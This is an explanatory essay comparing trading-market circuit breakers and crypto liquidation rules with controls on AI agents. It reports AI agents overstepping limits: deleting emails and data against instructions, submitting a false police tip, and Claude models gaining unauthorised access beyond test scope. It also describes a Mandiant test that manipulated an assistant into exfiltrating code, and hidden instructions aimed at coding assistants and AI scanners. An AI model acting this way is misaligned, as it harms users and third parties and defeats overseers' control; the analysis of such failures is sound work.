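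Exchanges also had a market-wide limit, which would have stopped all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell by 7%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the summary of the SEC staff's study, explains why it wasn't triggered. The largest fund that tracks the index fell by 7.8%, and the shares it held lost 8% at current prices. The official index fell by only 5.2% because it still used Friday's closing prices for the many stocks that hadn't yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange. This aggregate cap had the right scope and an automatic trigger, but it failed because it relied on out-of-date prices.

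Some of the harm came from how trading restarted after halts. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, argues that the halts themselves worked and that the exchanges' uncoordinated reopening rules caused the trouble. NYSE Arca, for example, reopened a fund with an auction whose price had to fall within a set range of the last trade, so a fund whose fair price had moved outside that range could not reopen there. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that SEC staff also partly blamed that exchange's rules. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports the staff's finding that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows, which means that most of the halts interrupted the recovery.

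Reopening rules and the late opening of the New York Stock Exchange can't fully explain the price drops. A large fund that holds only Nasdaq shares had the same kind of drop, although all its shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy found that pauses were more common where trading surged and where offers to buy and sell became scarce.

One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the market opening. He had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a holding once its price falls by a chosen amount, in his case 15%. Prices dropped so fast that the holdings sold at losses of about 30%. A stop-loss order sets the price that triggers a sale but doesn't cap the loss, because there may be no one willing to buy at that price.

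The exchanges later changed their rules. Under an amendment that the SEC approved in a Federal Register order (2017), a pause lasts until the security's main exchange reopens trading in it. NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12* adds that the permitted range for the reopening price now widens every five minutes, so the price can't stay confined to a range where nobody wants to trade.

### Crypto liquidations, October 2025

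On 10 October 2025, after a threat of 100% US tariffs on China, cryptocurrency exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions that customers held with borrowed money, in about a day. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) describes the mechanism. A customer who trades with borrowed money has to keep enough collateral in the account. If the account's value falls below a threshold, the exchange sells the positions without asking. This rule limits how much the exchange can lose on each account separately. That day, the forced sales pushed prices down and triggered more forced sales, as in the models of funds with leverage limits. On some exchanges the volume of bitcoin on offer near the market price shrank by more than 90%, so each sale moved the price much further than usual.

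Some of the liquidated accounts were arguably sound. Many customers held USDe, a token designed to be worth $1, as collateral. Its price fell to around $0.65 on Binance, one of the largest exchanges, but stayed much closer to $1 elsewhere. Binance valued collateral at its own prices. A customer who needed $800 of collateral and held 1,000 tokens had enough at other exchanges' prices, but Binance valued the tokens at only $650, so the customer lost the position. According to FTI Consulting, this happened to thousands of accounts.

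When forced sales didn't cover what losing customers owed, the exchanges closed other customers' winning positions to make up the gap. Suppose a trader owned $1 million of a coin and had bet $1 million against it, so that gains on one would offset losses on the other. If the exchange closed the bet during the crash, the trader still owned the coin but had lost the protection. As in Citigroup's 2018 case, a rule that dealt with positions one at a time separated two positions that were safe together.

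People disagree about whether anything went wrong and, if so, what. FTI Consulting says the tariff threat triggered the sell-off, and blames heavy borrowing and the design of the exchanges for turning it into a spiral. Wright, in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age*, calls the crash a localised event and a stress test that the market broadly passed. Wright is an executive at LMAX Group, which runs trading venues and has an interest in the market's reputation.

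FTI Consulting agrees that the crash didn't stem from the failure of any major institution. But the tariff news reached every exchange at the same time, so it doesn't easily explain the gap in the price of USDe. The gap supports the view that Binance's own rules made matters worse there. The exchanges' limits protected the exchanges, while their customers, including some who had hedged, bore the losses.

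### Limits that worked

Regulators investigate major trading failures, so their published cases leave out the errors that limits stopped. If a limit on baskets stopped 99 typing errors out of 100, only the hundredth would lead to a fine and a public notice. These cases can show how a limit fails, but not how often it fails or how many small losses the limits on single orders prevent.

Firms could count such orders, but they don't always. The PRA notes that in 2020 Citigroup's auditors found that managers weren't monitoring how often traders overrode the warnings on their orders. The report of Citigroup's failure may also contain the best record of a limit working. The bank's limits on each stock removed $248 billion from the mistaken basket before it reached the algorithm, and that part caused no loss.

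The price limits on single shares allow a fairer test because exchanges record every pause, on good days and bad. These limits replaced a simpler set of trading halts in 2013. SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) compared the periods before and after in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*. Pauses became rarer for large companies and more common for smaller ones. The economists also counted cancelled trades as a rough measure of trades at obviously wrong prices. Cancellations fell at first, but they fell just as clearly among smaller companies that the new limits didn't yet cover, so something else was probably responsible. Once the limits covered every share, cancelled trades were more common than under the old halts.

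Their evidence on prices is more encouraging. After a pause, prices tended to return to their earlier range, which suggests that many pauses interrupted a brief shortage of buyers or sellers and spared people from trading at prices that wouldn't last. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, before either system existed, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges had to cancel them all. For most shares, the price bands now prevent a jump of that size in a single step. The SEC made the bands permanent in 2019, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*.

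## Limits on AI agents in use

On the morning of Knight Capital's loss, staff could watch the firm's positions grow on a screen, but nothing connected to that screen stopped a trade. Companies that run AI agents can end up in the same position, because some of the controls they rely on only report what an agent has done and don't stop it.

### Stops and alerts

| Control | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
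|---|---|---|
| Amazon's refund rule | One refund | The refund doesn't go through |
| Anthropic's rate limit | An organisation's requests per minute | Requests fail until the allowance refills |
| Anthropic's monthly limit | An organisation's spending on Claude | Requests fail |
| AWS activity alert | One event, such as starting a server | Staff get a message within minutes |
| AWS budget alert | A cloud bill | Staff get a message, perhaps a day late |
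| AWS budget action | A cloud bill | AWS withdraws permissions, perhaps hours late |
| OpenAI's central halt | One job | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order |

The delays at AWS come from the way it measures costs. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS records within minutes that someone has started a server or called an AI model, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. A company can have AWS cut off an account automatically when spending passes a budget, but AWS checks the budget only when it refreshes its cost figures. A thief with a stolen key could keep using it for hours, long enough to run up $14,000 in charges for Claude models. An alert that tracks only AI model spending shortens the delay, presumably because a jump in one service stands out sooner than a jump in the whole bill.

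Thieves do steal such keys. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers who hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it have left victims with bills of more than $100,000 in a day, and of up to $1 million. A cap on the size of each request would hardly slow them down, but a hard monthly limit would restrict total spending no matter who holds the key. At the lowest standard limit for Claude, a thief could spend at most $500 in a month. But a company that normally spends $200,000 a month on models can't set its limit that low, and a thief who uses up the limit also shuts down the company's own agents. Separate limits for each team or agent help with both problems, since a stolen key then exposes only that team's or agent's share of the budget.

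Spending limits also differ in which bill they cover. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a vendor of controls for agents, describes an agent that ran up a bill with AWS by setting up its own computing infrastructure. A limit on calls to the AI model doesn't count that cost. Suppose an agent makes one five-cent call and uses the answer to rent servers at $100 an hour. Halting the agent a minute later doesn't switch off the servers, which cost $2,400 a day.

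Limits on where an agent may send data can fail for a similar reason. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The testers told a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it a password for an account they controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant could copy confidential code to the testers' account without breaking the limit. Approving specific accounts rather than whole websites would have blocked the transfer.

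### An accounting agent in a loop

The $50,000 bill in Pogorelec's headline comes from a case in Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Churchill (2026) retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services company used an agent to find and resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. In less than an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

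That works out to at most about $3.33 a call, at more than four calls a second. As at Knight Capital, but on a smaller scale, many cheap actions added up to a large total. If every call cost $3.33, different limits would have led to very different bills.

| Limit | Cost in the first hour |
|---|---|
| At most $5 per call | $50,000 |
| At most 60 calls a minute | $12,000 |
| A budget of $1,000 for the job | $1,000 |
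| A halt after 200 calls | $670 |
| A halt after ten calls about one record | $33 |

The cap on each call does nothing here, and the rate limit only slows the spending, so a second hour would cost another $12,000. The budget is the most dependable of the five because it limits the total directly, and Churchill argues for one that software checks before each paid call. But the budget has to leave room for ordinary work. If the agent needs $10,000 of calls at the end of every month, a loop on a quiet day could cost nearly that much before anything stopped it.

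The limit on calls about one record avoids this, because an agent rarely has a good reason to try the same correction thousands of times. It resembles the European rule that a trading system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions. But the limit works only if software outside the agent can tell that the calls concern the same record, which is easy for a ledger with numbered entries and much harder for research on the web.

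An alert based on billing data would have been nearly useless, because at the agent's pace a day's delay means a bill of $1.2 million. An alert on the number of calls could have worked if someone had been there to read it. A response within ten minutes would have kept the cost to about $8,000.

Besides running up the cloud bill, the agent disrupted real transactions while it looped, because it could write directly to the company's live billing databases. Even the $33 limit would have allowed it several attempts at changing live data. Churchill's remedy is to let the agent propose a correction and have a person or a second check apply it. This would slow the work, but most ledger corrections can probably wait.

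### Harm that a budget doesn't count

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw started deleting the emails of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting and had tested it on a dummy inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the agent lost the instruction while working through it. Yue had to switch off her computer to stop it. ICAEW also describes an agent in the programming tool Cursor that deleted a user's data although its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for.

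Nothing outside the agent enforced either instruction, so neither was a cap in the way a bank's payment limit is. An email service could enforce a cap by refusing to delete more than twenty messages unless the owner clicks to approve. That cap would be counted in messages because their loss has no dollar equivalent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, gives a longer list of such cases. It describes Claude's actions on real websites, some run by federal, state and local agencies in the US. Restrictions on the model did not always hold. In one case, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam.

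Sending it must have cost almost nothing. If detectives had believed it, they could have wasted days on it or suspected an innocent person, and no budget for the model would have included that harm. A rule requiring approval before any agent submits a form to an outside organisation would have covered the case, but agents whose job is filling in forms would then need a great many approvals.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. This is the company's own assessment, and it covers only the cases it had found by then. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and a count of failures can't show how common they are without the number of agents that ran.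 The count does suggest that these failures are more than a few isolated cases.

### Two months to notice, 35 seconds to stop

The false tip dates from July, and Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took even longer to find a more serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, from January, was in a set of tests that also had internet access but that the search had missed. Anthropic found those tests only in August.

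Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as bad. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to get through the 9.2 million, so a company at this scale has little choice but to use AI to check AI. But a reviewer built on the same kind of model as the agent may overlook the same things. Finding the four known incidents again is only mildly reassuring, because people already knew what those looked like.

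The four incidents also had a common origin. The same partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. The four sandboxes were therefore closer to one safeguard than to four, though they would have looked separate from outside.

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet, and Claude's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where the safeguards are on. But one clean run is weak evidence that an agent will stay within scope, since about four in five of these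 runs were clean. If the runs were independent, ten runs would have a 90% chance of including at least one that went beyond scope.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents reported that summer partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The British institute also no longer enables internet access by default in its security tests.

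OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test whether the containment holds.

Cutting off internet access prevents a class of harm as long as the sandbox works. A faster halt shortens only the last stage of an incident. With OpenAI's 35-second halt, the accounting agent would have made about 146 more calls after someone ordered it to stop, at a cost of roughly $490. Detection still has no time limit, so a faster halt would hardly have helped in the Philadelphia case.

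Testing without the internet is safer, but the companies probably learn somewhat less from it. An agent that has never had live access during testing may behave differently once a customer gives it a browser, much as OpenClaw did when it moved from a dummy inbox to a real one.

### Shared models and shared tools

How much damage a fault shared by many agents could do depends on what the agents can do and how much they have in common. Stein's March 2026 study measured a good deal of what agents can do, but little of what they have in common. It covers 177,436 publicly available tools, with download figures for 42,498 of them. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein also found tools for financial transactions, and describes them as a fast-growing area of potentially high-stakes actions.

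The growth in tools that change things, not just read them, came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software can cap a refund tool by checking its amount field against a limit, but a tool that clicks a mouse has no such field, and a click on "Pay" looks much like a click on "Back". A company that gives its agent a browser therefore has to set the payment limit somewhere else, such as on the bank account or card.

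Downloads don't show whether an agent used a tool, or which model the agent ran on. Stein's ratings of how much is at stake come from a US database of occupations, which scores how much people's decisions matter in the jobs each tool supports, so they don't measure losses. The study therefore can't be used to estimate the correlation between one agent's failures and another's, which is the number the fleet calculations depend on most.

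Stein did measure a different kind of common dependence. The study found signs that AI had helped write 28% of the servers, the small programs that supply tools to agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounted for 69% of those, or about 19% of all servers. Among new servers, the share written with AI rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If Claude Code tends to make a certain mistake, that mistake could be present in tools at thousands of companies, including companies whose agents run on some other model. Splitting a fleet between two models wouldn't protect it from a fault in a tool that both use. Nobody has shown that such a fault exists.

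Stein's warnings go well beyond these measurements. One bad update to a popular model could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure, and many agents withdrawing money at once could set off a bank run. Stein says structural risks of this kind are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. The study cites more ordinary damage that has already happened, such as deleted databases, exposed patient records and thefts of cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

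Attackers already exploit what companies' AI tools have in common. Mandiant investigated an intrusion at a software company in which an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned, and a worm then spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories. Mandiant also found one group using hidden instructions to manipulate both coding assistants and AI security scanners. A company that uses an AI scanner to check an AI programmer's work therefore can't assume that the two will fail independently.

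### Those who would pay for a common failure

Insurers cap the payout on each policy, but they still have to pay every claim that a shared fault causes. Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could cope with a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used AI agents. He said they couldn't afford a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

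This judgement is based on experience rather than claims data. If the accounting agent's loop had struck 10,000 insured companies, their cloud bills would have totalled $500 million, roughly what Kalinich thinks the industry could absorb from a single client. To cause a larger total loss, a shared fault would have to cost each company more than a runaway cloud bill, for instance by stopping its transactions for a week.

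Financial regulators worry more about agents behaving alike than about agents malfunctioning. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify shocks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had raised similar concerns in November 2024 and also warned that many firms depend on a few suppliers. Both bodies were describing what might happen, and their reasoning was close to that of the market models with value-at-risk limits. Stein notes that some regulators already track how far critical firms depend on a small number of models, and describes a trial with British financial authorities to monitor the tools agents use for transactions. Regulators can use such monitoring to see where a shock would hit,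 but not to estimate how likely one is.

*When machines attack* (2026), from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, addresses the different danger of attackers who use AI. It argues that frontier models reduce the skill, time and resources needed for a sophisticated attack, though they also help defenders find flaws sooner. If attacks become easy enough to launch against many banks at once, the banks' losses could be correlated even if their systems had nothing in common.

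In the Australian government paper *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute sort agents by who governs them. One organisation may control all the agents, several may share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. Their main point is that the available controls move further out of a company's reach with each step from the first arrangement to the last.

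A shared budget, for example, can be enforced within one company by a single gate that checks every payment before it goes out. A group of companies could agree to run such a gate together, though each would have to reveal its payments and accept that some would be refused because of the others' payments. Nobody can install such a gate on the open internet. A company can still limit what its own agents pay there, but not what it loses when other people's agents crash a supplier's website or empty a market of goods. Reid and colleagues offer this as a framework for deciding who can act, and they acknowledge gaps in the evidence on how groups of agents fail.

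No large loss on public record appears to have come from many companies' AI agents failing together. The accounting agent belonged to one company, and the four incidents that shared a misconfigured test environment all involved one developer's models. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because tools that let agents act on the world have only recently come to make up most of the usage Stein tracks, and rare shocks take time to appear.
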